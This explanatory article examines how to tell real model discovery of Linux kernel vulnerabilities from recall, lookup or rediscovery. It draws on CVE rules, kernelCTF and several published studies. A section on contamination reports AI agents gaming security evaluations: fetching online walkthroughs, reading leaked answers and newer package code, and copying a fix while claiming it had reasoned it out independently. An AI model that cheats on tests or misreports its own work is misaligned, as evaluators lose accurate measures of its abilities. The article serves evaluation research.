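# Language models and Linux kernel vulnerabilities: what counts as discovery and what is recall

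## What are kernel vulnerabilities, and where are they written down?

The Linux kernel is the central program of the Linux operating system. It divides a machine's processor, memory, disks and network connections among other programs and controls what each user may read or change. Phones, cloud servers and supercomputers run on it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now find, reproduce and exploit security flaws in the kernel, and the companies that build them publish counts of the flaws their models found. It is often hard to tell whether a flaw was new, because kernel developers work in public. A bug may have left traces in crash reports, mailing lists and the code's history long before anyone named it, and a model may have been trained on those traces.

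Attackers prize kernel flaws because the kernel has full privileges and sets the limits on what ordinary programs can do. Its file systems, network code and device drivers all run with those privileges in one shared memory space, so a single bug in any of them can compromise the whole system, as *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. For example, if an attacker with an ordinary account can make the kernel overwrite its record of who is an administrator, the attacker becomes an administrator. Going from ordinary user to full administrator ("root") on the same machine is called local privilege escalation.

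Most of the kernel is C code, which can read and write memory with few automatic checks, so many serious kernel bugs are memory errors. In an out-of-bounds write, code writes past the edge of the block it has reserved. One such bug was in ipset, a kernel feature that keeps groups of IP addresses in compact tables. A routine did not check that a requested address fell inside the table's range, so the kernel could alter memory that belonged to something else.

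A use-after-free happens when the kernel frees a block of memory but keeps using it, even though it may by then hold other data. *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes one in ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the kernel. One connection could log off and free a user's record while another connection was still using it. That bug is also a race condition, an error that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular order. Races can remain in the kernel for decades because that order may almost never occur in normal use. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes one between two routines that handle raw network sockets. It had been in the kernel since 2005 when the researcher Quang Le found it, and the fix took two lines.

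### From bug to exploit

A bug is a mistake in code, and most bugs are of no use to an attacker. The next stage is a proof of concept, a program that triggers the bug and shows that it is real without gaining control of the machine. For memory bugs, the evidence is usually a crash on a kernel built with KASAN, a detector that flags illegal memory accesses as they occur. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires a reproducer with every security report, on the grounds that an issue nobody can reproduce is not exploitable and therefore not a security bug.

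An exploit must also turn one stray memory access into something an attacker wants, such as root access, on a normal kernel with its defences switched on. One of these defences, address randomisation (KASLR), places the kernel at a different spot in memory each time the machine starts. An attacker who can overwrite memory then does not know where the valuable targets are, and usually needs a further information leak to find them. Another defence scatters memory allocations randomly over several pools, so the attacker cannot count on placing chosen data next to the faulty object. These defences leave the bug in place but make it harder to exploit. Le's exploit got past the randomised pools and one other protection. When a method for turning a kind of bug into control works on other bugs too, researchers call it an exploitation technique.

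These stages matter when deciding what counts as a vulnerability. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, reserves the term for bugs that let users cross a boundary they should not, for instance by reading another user's protected data, changing the kernel's memory, or crashing the machine without the necessary rights. A leaked kernel address is only a weakness, as is a way around address randomisation with no demonstrated attack. Crashes that require administrator rights or a maliciously crafted disk image count as ordinary bugs.

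A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix or public description exists when someone finds it. Google's kernelCTF, a bounty programme that pays researchers for working kernel exploits, uses the strictest version of this definition. It accepts a bug as a zero-day only if the main kernel source has no patch for it and it has not been disclosed in any form, including in an automated crash report.

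An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually through its fix, but still unpatched on many machines. This happens in Linux because fixes reach users in stages. A fix lands first in the mainline, the main development version. Maintainers then copy it into older "stable" and "long-term" branches, and distributions such as Ubuntu and Android copy it from those branches. According to Pu and colleagues, this often takes dozens of days and occasionally more than half a year. In the meantime, anyone can read the fix and work out the flaw.

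### One bug's public record

Much of this history is public, as the ipset bug shows. Developers record every change to the kernel source as a commit, with an author, an explanation and a unique identifier. Commit 72205fc68bd1 introduced the faulty code when it added the type of address table in question. Wiz's *CVE-2024-53141*, an entry in a cloud-security company's database, traces the flaw to Linux 2.6.39, a version from 2011, which means it was in publicly available source code for thirteen years.

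Google runs a service called syzbot that tests current kernels by fuzzing, which means running huge numbers of partly random operations and watching for crashes. Syzbot automatically mails its findings to the kernel's mailing lists and tracks them on a public dashboard, according to the documentation for syzkaller, the fuzzer it uses. *Syzbot BoF*, by the Google engineers Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2024), reports that syzbot had produced about 12,300 findings since it began reporting in 2017, and that some 4,800 kernel commits mentioned syzbot or syzkaller.

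On 11 November 2024, syzbot emailed a report of an illegal read just past the end of an eight-byte block of memory. The email listed the functions involved, with line numbers, and linked to a small program that reproduced the crash. A proof of concept was therefore public before a fix was, and by Google's definition the bug could no longer be a zero-day.

The subject line of that report ended in "(2)" because syzbot (2020) had already reported a crash with the same title in the same function. The ipset maintainer, József Kadlecsik, had traced the earlier crashes to a different cause, memory blocks of the wrong size, and fixed them in one commit that closed at least five syzbot reports. A matching crash title is therefore weak evidence that a finding is old, since different bugs can share a title. The number of crash reports is also a poor count of bugs, because one bug can produce many reports.

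Discussion started within a day. On 12 November syzbot publicly tested a trial patch and found that the crash remained. The same day a developer, Jeongjun Park (2024), posted a one-line correction. Kadlecsik called it "a good catch" and asked for a second version without a now-redundant check. The final patch, which added two lines and removed five, went to the network maintainers on 14 November. A fix commit like this is the most informative single item in a bug's record. In the commit message, Park explains the missing check and uses the word "vulnerability". A "Fixes" tag identifies the commit that introduced the error, and a "Reported-by" tag credits syzbot. More recent commits may disclose help from a model, since under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, fixes that an AI system wrote should carry an "Assisted-by" tag.

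Older branches lagged behind. On 2 December, syzbot hit a crash with the same title on the long-term kernel 6.1.119. This time syzbot had no reproducer, so it is probably the same bug, but that is unproven.

The bug received the number CVE-2024-53141 on 6 December, three weeks after the fix. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the international numbering scheme for publicly disclosed flaws. OSV's *CVE-2024-53141* (2024) repeats Park's explanation almost word for word and lists the commit that introduced the bug and the nine that fixed it in the mainline and older branches.

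By then the bug had also entered kernelCTF, which Google (2023) launched in June 2023 with a top reward of $133,337 per submission. When Google's engineers copied Park's fix into Google's version of Linux, they labelled it "KCTF-35f56c5", after the programme and the first characters of the fix commit. Participants must publish their exploits with a step-by-step explanation before Google pays, so the programme has produced a large public collection of explained exploits. The rules recommend waiting 30 days after disclosure before publishing, so that users can patch. The programme also rewards new exploitation techniques, even on bugs that someone has already exploited.

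Researchers also publish independent analyses of kernel bugs. On 7 January 2025, the researcher u1f383 (2025) explained the cause of one bug and how to exploit it in *CVE-2024-53141 an OOB write vulnerability in netfilter ipset*. Syzbot had reported the same bug as an out-of-bounds read, while u1f383 described an out-of-bounds write. A crash report shows the illegal access that the detector caught, but the bug may allow a worse one.

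Later accounts got the chronology wrong. Wiz gives the date of discovery as 6 December 2024, the day the CVE record appeared. Cyber Security News' *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Let Attackers Escalate Privilege* called the flaw "newly discovered" and credited it to two researchers who had published an exploit. By 18 April 2025, five months after the fix, a social media post collected in Intruder's *CVE-2024-53141* had announced a "New Linux Kernel 0-Day". Anyone who relied on these pages to check whether a bug was new would get the date, the finder, or both wrong. The mailing lists and the commit history are better evidence, and syzkaller's *Reporting Linux kernel bugs* tells people to check them and the syzbot dashboard before reporting a bug as new.

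Even that search has limits. Some findings are public but nobody acts on them. The security research team qriousec recounts that researchers at NCC Group reported CVE-2022-32250 as their own find, then learned that syzbot had triggered it in November 2021 and no one had investigated. Other findings stay private for a while. Someone who finds a serious flaw can report it in confidence to the maintainers and the kernel's security team, and the team may hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases. The 2026 version of *Security bugs* restricts confidential reporting by telling reporters to treat any bug they identified with AI assistance as public. When a fix does appear, it may not be labelled as a security fix. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, writes in *Linux CVE assignment process* (2026) that the security team does not identify or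 announce security fixes.

### What a kernel CVE number means

A CVE number for the kernel mainly records that a flaw was fixed, though outsiders often take it as proof that somebody discovered something serious. Under the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the kernel's CVE team normally issues a number only after a fix has reached a stable branch, and it identifies the flaw by its fix commit. A finder can ask for a number before then, but unfixed bugs do not receive one automatically.

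The documentation describes the team as "overly cautious" in assigning numbers, because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable and the danger is often not apparent when the bug is fixed. Lee Jones, a team member, explained on the news site LWN that during the first full release under this system, three people read and voted on every patch entering the stable branch, and a patch received a number if all three voted in favour. They did not consider likely impact, because a flaw that nobody can reach on one system may be easy to exploit on another. In July 2026, 432 numbers appeared within two days. Wheeler (2026), writing on a security mailing list, called this expected, since the team assigns a number whenever it cannot rule out a vulnerability.

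The kernel project uses both a narrow and a broad definition of a vulnerability. A crash that its threat model classes as an ordinary bug may still receive a CVE number once someone fixes it. A list of kernel CVEs credited to a language model therefore usually shows that the model's reports led to accepted fixes, but not how many of those flaws an attacker could use.

Severity also varies from system to system. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-53141* rates an attack on the ipset bug as highly complex because the existing reproducer failed on Red Hat's kernels, although kernelCTF participants had built a working exploit elsewhere. A bug without a CVE number is not necessarily new or harmless. According to the documentation, the team sometimes overlooks fixes.

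### Training cutoffs and agents

A language model learns from text published before a date called its training cutoff. Pu and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, both with a cutoff of 30 September 2024. Every document about the ipset bug dates from November 2024 or later, so neither version could have memorised the fix in training. Both could have seen the faulty code, which was thirteen years old, and the unrelated crash report of 2020. A model with a cutoff in 2026 could have read every document about the bug, including the exploit.

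We can infer less from a model's training cutoff when the model can use tools. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its requests and returns the results, in a loop, until the task is done. K-Repro, Pu and colleagues' agent, starts from a fix commit and tries to produce a proof of concept for the bug that the commit fixed. It can browse the kernel source, start a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running the kernel from one commit before the fix, compile and run test programs there, and examine the result with a debugger. Many agents can also search the web, and one that can might fetch u1f383's explanation during a run, whatever its cutoff. Its answer would then come from lookup, meaning material read during the run, whereas a model without web search would depend on reasoning or on recall of its training text. Pu and colleagues blocked internet access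 for this reason, and also instructed the agent not to look for existing proofs of concept.

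## What can it mean to say that a model discovered a vulnerability?

A company that announces that its model discovered a kernel vulnerability is claiming that the flaw is real and that nobody had reported it before. A crash on a running kernel can show the first and a search of the mailing lists can show the second, but neither is evidence for the other claim.

### How well established is the finding?

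The weakest kind of finding is a suspicion. For example, a model reads source code and reports that a function seems to use memory after freeing it. Models produce such reports easily and in large numbers. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, found several kernel flaws with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to the blogger mathewsachin (2026), Carlini also had hundreds more candidates he had not had time to check. Counting those as hundreds of vulnerabilities would be wrong, because many unverified reports turn out to be invalid, as the Linux kernel documentation on AI assistants warns.

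A finding is much stronger once someone has triggered the bug in a running kernel, though how that kernel was set up matters. Some errors appear only with unusual settings, or after a tester has modified the code to make a rare timing more likely. According to the Linux kernel documentation on security bugs, reporters should state such conditions, and an AI-generated report deserves serious doubt if its reproducer does not work.

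An ordinary user may not be able to trigger even a real crash. A test program running as root can trigger bugs that an attacker with a normal account cannot. Which bugs an ordinary user can trigger also depends on how the machine is set up. Many Linux systems offer user namespaces, which let an ordinary user act as administrator inside an isolated environment and so reach more of the kernel's code. Other systems disable them, and Google's kernelCTF bounty has paid an extra $20,000 for exploits that work without them. Most of the bugs that people send to the kernel's security team turn out to be ordinary bugs, sent there because the reporters did not know which boundaries the kernel is meant to defend.

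A bug that ordinary users can reach may still be useless to an attacker. A working exploit proves that the bug is useful on the system where the exploit ran. Failure to produce one is only weak evidence that the bug is useless, because finding and exploiting bugs are different skills. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working exploits, which showed that the flaws had been exploitable all along.

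Finally, the maintainers may accept the report and merge a fix. This is good independent evidence that the code was wrong, but maintainers may fix an obvious mistake that nobody has triggered, let alone exploited. An exploit can also work for months before any fix exists.

Published totals can mix findings at several of these levels. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, identified hundreds of issues in the Linux kernel. For a subset, it automatically produced 24 local privilege escalation exploits and 8 proofs of concept that leak kernel addresses. The kernel's threat model treats a leaked address as only a weakness, so the 24 exploits are the strongest part of the claim. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated pipeline with separate stages for finding flaws, validating them, assessing their exploitability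 and writing patches. Its figure of 948 local privilege escalation vulnerabilities counts flaws that the pipeline validated and wrote patches for, whether or not maintainers accepted those patches.

### To whom was it new?

A bug is new to the model if neither the model's training text nor anything it reads during the run describes the bug. The faulty code itself does not count as a description. A bug is new to the public if nobody has published a fix, a report or a crash that reveals it. It is new to the maintainers if nobody responsible for the code knows about it.

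A bug can be new in one of these senses and not in another. If a researcher reported a flaw in confidence last week, the maintainers know about it but the public does not. If a crash report has sat unread on a public dashboard for a year, the bug is public but the maintainers do not know about it. Some maintainers may also know about a bug when others do not. For example, the developer of a network protocol may have fixed a bug in the mainline while the stable branch maintainers do not know that they need the fix.

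The term "zero-day" can hide these differences. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) uses it for vulnerabilities unknown to the agent beforehand, and tests agents on 14 real-world vulnerabilities. A bug could therefore count as a zero-day in such an experiment years after it was fixed. KernelCTF reserves the term for bugs that nobody has disclosed in any form. Both usages are reasonable, but a reader who knows only KernelCTF's could conclude from the paper's title that the agents had found flaws nobody knew about.

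Jacob Bachmeyer argued on a security mailing list in April 2026 that flaws found by a model should count as already known, because anyone who asks a model a similar question should get a similar result. Kroah-Hartman, writing as Greg KH (2026) in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, added that different groups were reporting the same kernel bugs within days of each other. A week later Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed a rule that any security bug found by AI is public, in an email that Peisach (2026) quotes in *Documentation*.

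Several groups finding the same bug within days of each other is a good argument against keeping such bugs secret, since secrecy protects nobody if attackers can find them just as quickly. It doesn't settle whether a discovery was original, because the bug may have been unknown to everyone until that week.

### One bug, five outcomes

Imagine that the kernel supports a messaging protocol called Plum. When a user closes a Plum connection, the kernel frees the connection's record but does not stop a timer that resends unanswered messages. If the timer goes off later, it uses the freed record. The cases below all involve this bug and differ only in what is public about it and what material the model is given.

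Suppose nobody has ever described the bug. A researcher gives the model Plum's source code but no internet access, and the model reports the problem with the timer. In this case, the model has found a new bug.

Now suppose that syzbot, Google's automated crash finder, had published a crash caused by the timer three weeks earlier, after the model's training cutoff. The researcher gives the model the same code and gets the same answer. This is a rediscovery, which means finding a bug that someone else has already found, without being told about it. The model did the same work as before, so the result is equally good evidence of its ability, although the maintainers gain less from it. The model's output is the same in both cases, so the researcher has to search the public record to tell them apart.

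A variant is a different bug that repeats the mistake behind a known one. Suppose nobody has reported the Plum bug, but developers have just fixed the same mistake in an older protocol called Damson. The researcher shows the model the Damson fix and asks whether the mistake occurs anywhere else, and the model points to Plum's timer. The model has found a bug that nobody knew about, but the researcher had already shown it which mistake to look for.

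Researchers can automate this kind of search. The security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, built a system that extracts patterns from old CVE records and looks for similar flaws in other code. Other agents remove duplicates and likely false alarms before engineers check the rest. OpenAI reports that the system found many additional issues in the projects under review.

In a reproduction, the model triggers a known bug after being told about it. Here the researcher gives the model the public Plum fix and an unpatched kernel, and the model writes a program that makes the timer use the freed record. Pu and colleagues set their agent, K-Repro, this kind of task. It can be difficult because a fix shows which code was wrong but not necessarily how to reach it at the right moment.

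The last possibility is a new exploit for a known bug. The Plum fix and a program that triggers the crash are both public, and the researcher asks the model to gain root access on an unpatched test machine. The model writes the first exploit that does so, and this exploit is new even if it uses only known methods. The CVE Program's *CVE DQAF Role Inventory* separates this work from finding bugs by listing "exploit developer" as a role for people who build on existing descriptions of a flaw.

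| Outcome | Is the bug new to the model? | To the public? | To the maintainers? | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bug | Yes | Yes | Yes | The bug |
| Rediscovery | Yes | Usually not | Usually not | An independent finding of the same bug |
| Variant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Another place where a known mistake occurs |
| Reproduction | No | No | No | A program that triggers the bug |
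| New exploit for a known bug | No | No | No | A way to use the bug |

Telling a variant from a rediscovery requires a rule for when two flaws are the same bug. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which govern the organisations that issue CVE numbers, rely mainly on whether developers could fix each flaw independently. Developers could fix Plum without touching Damson, so the two should get separate numbers. If one error occurs only because of another, the pair counts as one vulnerability. An issuer who cannot tell whether two flaws are independent should assign a single number.

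KernelCTF has a simpler rule. If one commit fixes several vulnerabilities, Google assumes that they share a cause and treats further submissions for the same target as duplicates. If a developer fixed Plum and Damson in one commit, they would count as two vulnerabilities under the CVE rules but one under kernelCTF's. Two people could therefore honestly report different counts of a model's findings just because they followed different rules.

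### Hard cases

Suppose a developer removed the Plum bug while tidying up the timer code and never mentioned security. A model that later finds the bug in an older kernel has rediscovered it, even if no vulnerability database lists it. Such databases have always had gaps. *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024) reports that maintainers who copied only fixes with CVE numbers under the old system missed hundreds of security-related fixes. Under the new system, the kernel's CVE team gave numbers to 863 of the 16,514 commits between versions 6.7.1 and 6.8.9, or about 5%. The team also withdrew 65 numbers in its first four months, after people objected to them.

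A model might instead read the tidying commit and recognise that it closed a security hole. The model would then have learned something the developer may not have known, though it would not have found the bug itself. Attackers can use this kind of knowledge. In *OtterRoot*, Pinto describes watching new kernel commits for fixes to exploitable bugs and attacking systems that had not yet received the fixes. Pinto says this gave "0day-like capabilities", but credits another researcher with the original discovery.

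Others use the word "discovered" more freely. Zer0Con's *Exploiting a Missed Linux Kernel Patch in a KernelCTF Instance* (2024), a conference abstract, announces a vulnerability that the speakers "discovered" in nftables, part of the kernel's firewall. Developers had already fixed it in the mainline, but the stable kernels lacked the fix for more than eight months. If the speakers found the flaw by studying the code, they rediscovered it. If they started from the mainline fix, they discovered that the stable kernels lacked it. That finding was valuable because people were still running those kernels.

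Crashes that syzbot has listed but nobody has analysed are also hard to classify. If a model finds the underlying bug from source code alone, it has rediscovered the bug. If it starts from the crash report, syzbot deserves the credit for finding the bug, but the model may deserve credit for explaining it. The explanation is sometimes more important, as when NCC Group explained the bug behind a neglected syzbot crash.

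If people discussed a bug but never fixed it, whether a model discovered it depends on what they wrote. Suppose a developer told a mailing list a year ago that closing a Plum connection leaves its timer running on freed memory. A model that reports the bug today has rediscovered it, because it was already public. If the developer wrote only that Plum sometimes crashes, the model has found a cause that nobody knew. Google's rules use the term "1-day without a patch" for a bug that is public but unfixed, where "1-day" is another name for an n-day. Such a bug can be more dangerous than most n-days because users have no update to install.

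A fix may also be incomplete. For example, it might stop the timer when a user closes a connection but not when the network drops it. The CVE rules let the issuer treat the remaining flaw either as a new vulnerability or as part of the old one. Reporting that a model found an earlier fix to be incomplete is clearer than using either label.

### Why bounties, CVE records and experiments use different definitions

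Google does not want its bounty programme to pay a zero-day bonus to someone who copied a public crash report, so any earlier disclosure disqualifies a bug, even if the researcher never saw that disclosure. Google also has to establish who came first without learning the details of an unfixed bug, so researchers submit a checksum, a short string of characters computed from the exploit file. The checksum reveals nothing useful about the exploit, but it lets Google confirm later that the researcher had that exact file when they submitted the checksum. The researcher must also report the bug to the kernel's security team within seven days and make sure that the eventual fix credits them.

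The bounty pays for new exploitation techniques even when the bug is not new ($20,000 in an earlier version; Google, 2022). Defenders can learn from a second exploit for an old bug, though not from a second report of it.

CVE records exist so that everyone can refer to the same flaw by the same name. For that purpose, the flaw must be distinct and public, but it hardly matters whether a person or a model found it, or whether the finder had read about it somewhere. The CVE Program tells issuers to number vulnerabilities rather than fixes, whether or not a fix exists. The kernel's team normally waits for a fix, so a kernel bug can be public, and even exploitable, without having a number.

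Old bugs are useful for testing what a model can do because experimenters already know the right answers. The definition they need depends on the ability they are testing. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) studies n-days, which it calls "one-day vulnerabilities", and assumes that the attacker has a description of the flaw. That assumption suits a test of exploitation, but in a test of discovery the description would give away the answer.

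### How much of the credit belongs to the model?

Saying "the model discovered it" can also leave out a good deal of human work. The most useful question about each human contribution is how much it revealed about that particular bug.

Choosing which code a model examines can give it a lot of information about where a bug is. When Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a flaw in the file-sharing server ksmbd, he gave it about 12,000 lines of code and asked for use-after-free bugs, according to the security company Upwind. The kernel has more than 30 million lines, so this was less than a two-thousandth of it. Heelan writes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he was already auditing ksmbd and had found bugs there himself. He had therefore given the model a promising place to search, though it still had to locate an error that he had not pointed out.

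Naming a kind of flaw also gives the model a hint, and the strength of the hint depends on why the person chose that kind. A researcher who asks about use-after-free bugs in every part of the kernel gives away nothing about Plum. But if the researcher has just seen Plum crash and asks whether any of its timers use freed memory, the researcher has already made most of the discovery.

People can build years of experience into the program that runs the search. They decide how to divide up the code, which tools the model gets and what evidence counts as confirmation. OpenAI's kernel pipeline uses "scout" and "analyst" agents for discovery, so models do the searching within a process that people designed. A program that runs unchanged over the whole kernel gives the model no clue about any particular bug. The model and the program then share credit for the finding, and the same model in a plain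 chat window might have missed it.

Readers are most likely to overlook the contribution of whoever sorts true reports from false ones. If a model produces 100 reports and only 2 are real, the person who identifies those 2 has done much of the discovering, because each report had only a 2% chance of being right before it was checked. If 90 are real, the person has mostly done quality control. If a program can test each report by triggering the bug, much of the sorting may need no human judgement. In OpenAI's project, Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every security issue before it reached a maintainer, because the models still produced many false positives. To divide the credit, readers need to know how many reports the model produced as well as how many were confirmed.

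*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Carlini as saying of remotely exploitable memory flaws in the kernel, "I have never found one of these in my life before." He found several with the model. Carlini works for the company that makes it, but his record suggests that the model supplied skill or patience that he had not previously brought to the task. The same success by someone who already finds such bugs for a living would be weaker evidence, since they might have found the next one without the model.

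Official records capture little of this. lmodel's *Enum*, a list of the credit roles in CVE records, includes "finder", "reporter", "analyst" and "tool", so a record can name a person as finder and a model as tool even if the model located the bug unaided. In the kernel's history, an "Assisted-by" tag shows that a model helped with a change, but not whether it found the bug or only wrote the fix. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" tag, which certifies the right to submit the code, and that person takes full responsibility for the code. A finder who also writes the fix doesn't need a "Reported-by" tag, so counting those tags misses some discoveries.

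Researchers' own accounts can be just as brief. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), a researcher reports finding a use-after-free bug in the kernel's network scheduler "with the help of AI" and then writing an exploit for it. The researcher adds that finishing the exploit quickly took priority over understanding every part of it. "With the help of AI" could mean that a model explained some unfamiliar code, or that it found the bug on its own.

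## How does known material get into a model's answer?

A model may have learned about a kernel bug in training. It may also come across the answer during a run, on a web page, in a file on the test machine, in a newer version of the software or in the prompt. Testers who keep full logs can usually see what a model read during the run, but they have to infer from its output what it learned in training.

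### Training data

A model's training data may include any write-up, patch or exploit published before the training cutoff. Pu and colleagues recognised this risk in their experiment, since many of their kernelCTF bugs had explanations and exploit code online before the cutoff. The models they tested did slightly better on bugs fixed before the cutoff than on later ones, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

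Tests on ordinary application software provide clearer evidence of recall. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) reviewed a benchmark run by the security company Endor Labs. Coding agents had to change open-source programs so that the programs worked and passed security tests, and the instructions banned every method of recovering an existing fix. Endor Labs confirmed 182 cases in which an agent broke the rules and attributed 137 of them to recall from training.

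The strongest sign was text that an agent could not plausibly have worked out from the faulty code. Some agents reproduced the original developers' comments word for word for hundreds of characters, occasionally including typos. Others wrote CVE numbers that appeared in the real patch but nowhere in the task. After the company corrected for cheating and some scoring errors, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved securely in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%.

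Copied text can show that a model remembered an answer, but original wording doesn't rule out recall, because a model could remember where a bug is and describe it in fresh words. A matching fix is also weak evidence of recall when the fix is short. Jeongjun Park's first patch for the ipset bug changed one line, and two people who understood the bug could easily have written the same line.

A model might also have learned the repaired code without reading about the repair. The kernel's source is public in many versions. If a tester gives the model an old version of a file and it trained on a newer one, it may notice a missing check simply because it has seen the same function with the check in place. Its answer would then read just like careful code review.

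### Web search

In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test logs for cheating and found agents that had looked up answers online. In one of its tests, Cybench, models solve puzzles from past hacking competitions by finding a secret string. OpenAI's GPT-5 used online solutions to solve these puzzles three times, and the older o3 did so once. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of the secret string, and submitted what it found.

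This kind of lookup leaves a clear trace in the log, which contains both the command that fetched the page and the text that came back. But the agents in these runs used general programming tools to reach the web, so a tester who checks only for a dedicated search tool would miss the lookup.

Hamin and Edelman, who wrote CAISI's overview of the findings, report that models succeeded by using online solutions in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs. The rate is low, but the logs include many older models that never succeeded this way. Lookup can matter much more elsewhere. According to CAISI's *Background*, the testing company Scale AI found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in its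 cybersecurity tests.

Models also look up known material outside tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents obtained an exploit for an already public Linux kernel flaw and adapted it to work on one of the company's machines, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*. The agents reused a known exploit rather than discovering the flaw themselves.

### Files on the test machine and package servers

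Testers often build a task from an old bug by returning the code to its state just before the fix. If they start from a full copy of the project's repository, the later commits may still be there. For a kernel bug, those could include the fix commit and its explanation of what was wrong, which an agent could read with a single command.

CAISI looked for this in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs in open-source libraries. It found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes viewed commits made after the task's starting point, but never the fix for the bug it was working on. A command that searches the history is therefore only a warning sign, and a tester has to check which commits it returned to know whether the agent saw the fix.

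The answer can also be in a less obvious place. CAISI once accidentally left a Cybench answer in a configuration file, and agents found it. In one of Compagna's cases, Claude Opus 4.8 had to repair Mako, a Python library for generating web pages. The agent found a second, already repaired copy of Mako among the packages installed in the project's folder. It copied the repaired code character for character, including a comment that cited a bug number. It then wrote that this copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", although the log contained no earlier draft. A model's own account of how it reached an answer is therefore poor evidence.

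Known material can also reach a model's answer through package servers, the sites from which programmers download ready-made software. Testers may leave these servers reachable so that agents can install what a task requires, but the latest version of a program includes its latest fixes. When CAISI allowed internet access for installing software, o3 sometimes downloaded a newer version of the library it was meant to repair and read how someone else had fixed the bug. It also fetched newer code directly from GitHub, a site where developers share code. CAISI found two successes of this kind across 498 tasks.

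In a kernel test, the equivalent would be a Linux distribution's server that offers the source code of an updated kernel. Installing a package is often legitimate, so the revealing sign is that the model obtains a newer version of the code under test and then runs a command to open the relevant file.

### The prompt

Sometimes the tester supplies the known material on purpose. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could turn known bugs, including 193 in the Linux kernel, into working exploits. Because the agents received a description of each bug and an input that triggered it, the test measured only exploitation. By default, they did not receive the patch.

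Shorter hints, such as a file name or a type of flaw, can help too. A CVE number contains almost no information about the bug, but it lets a model with web access find the public record, and it may prompt a model without access to recall that record.

Even the wording of a fix's commit message can help a model reproduce the bug. In Pu and colleagues' test, the stronger model reproduced 6 of the 8 bugs whose commit messages explained how to trigger them, but only 6 of the 13 whose messages did not mention a triggerable problem. These groups are too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

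Testers can also narrow the search by selecting the code, as Heelan did with ksmbd. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* describes a test in which the security company AISLE used two bugs that Anthropic had already disclosed in other operating systems. All eight models tested identified the FreeBSD bug, but only one fully identified the OpenBSD bug. AISLE argues that cheaper models can recover much of the same analysis once someone has narrowed the search to a small, relevant piece of code. The OpenBSD result suggests that this is true of some bugs and not others.

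Hints in a prompt are the easiest known material to detect, provided that the testers publish the prompt.

### The 2024 dispute over GPT-4

An early study shows how hard it is to tell these routes apart afterwards. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, by Richard Fang and three colleagues at the University of Illinois, tested 15 n-days, most of them in website software and none in the Linux kernel. The agent combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with a terminal, a web browser and web search. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five attempts when it had the CVE description, and one (7%) when it didn't. Nine other models exploited none even with the description.

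TechSpot's headline, *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, used the wrong term, since all the flaws were already public. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, raised a more serious problem. Public exploits existed for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to them. Because the agent could search the web, it might have found and run these exploits. Rohlf also tested GPT-4 without web access, giving it a CVE description, and it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. Though informal, this trial showed that a description alone was not always enough.

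Fang and colleagues had pointed out that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training cutoff, and that the agent exploited 9 of those (82%). This is good evidence against the suspicion that GPT-4 had memorised the exploits, but it doesn't answer Rohlf's objection, because the agent could look up pages newer than its training data. A log of what the agent read would have settled the matter, but the researchers published no logs or code. At OpenAI's request, they also withheld their prompts from the public, though they offered them to people who asked.

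The fall from 87% to 7% also has more than one possible explanation. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. Yet without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases, and exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaws had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited most of them. The description may also have helped by giving the agent something to search for. Fang and colleagues instead suspected poor planning, because the agent tended to choose one type of attack and never switch to another.

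Zhu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later ran a better-controlled test. In the version published in March 2026, they used only flaws from after GPT-4's cutoff and checked by hand that the agents did not search for them. A team of GPT-4 agents, each specialising in one type of attack, exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, about twice the rate of the original agent when it had no description of the flaw. So GPT-4 could exploit some flaws that it had neither memorised nor looked up, though at a lower rate than the 2024 headline figure.

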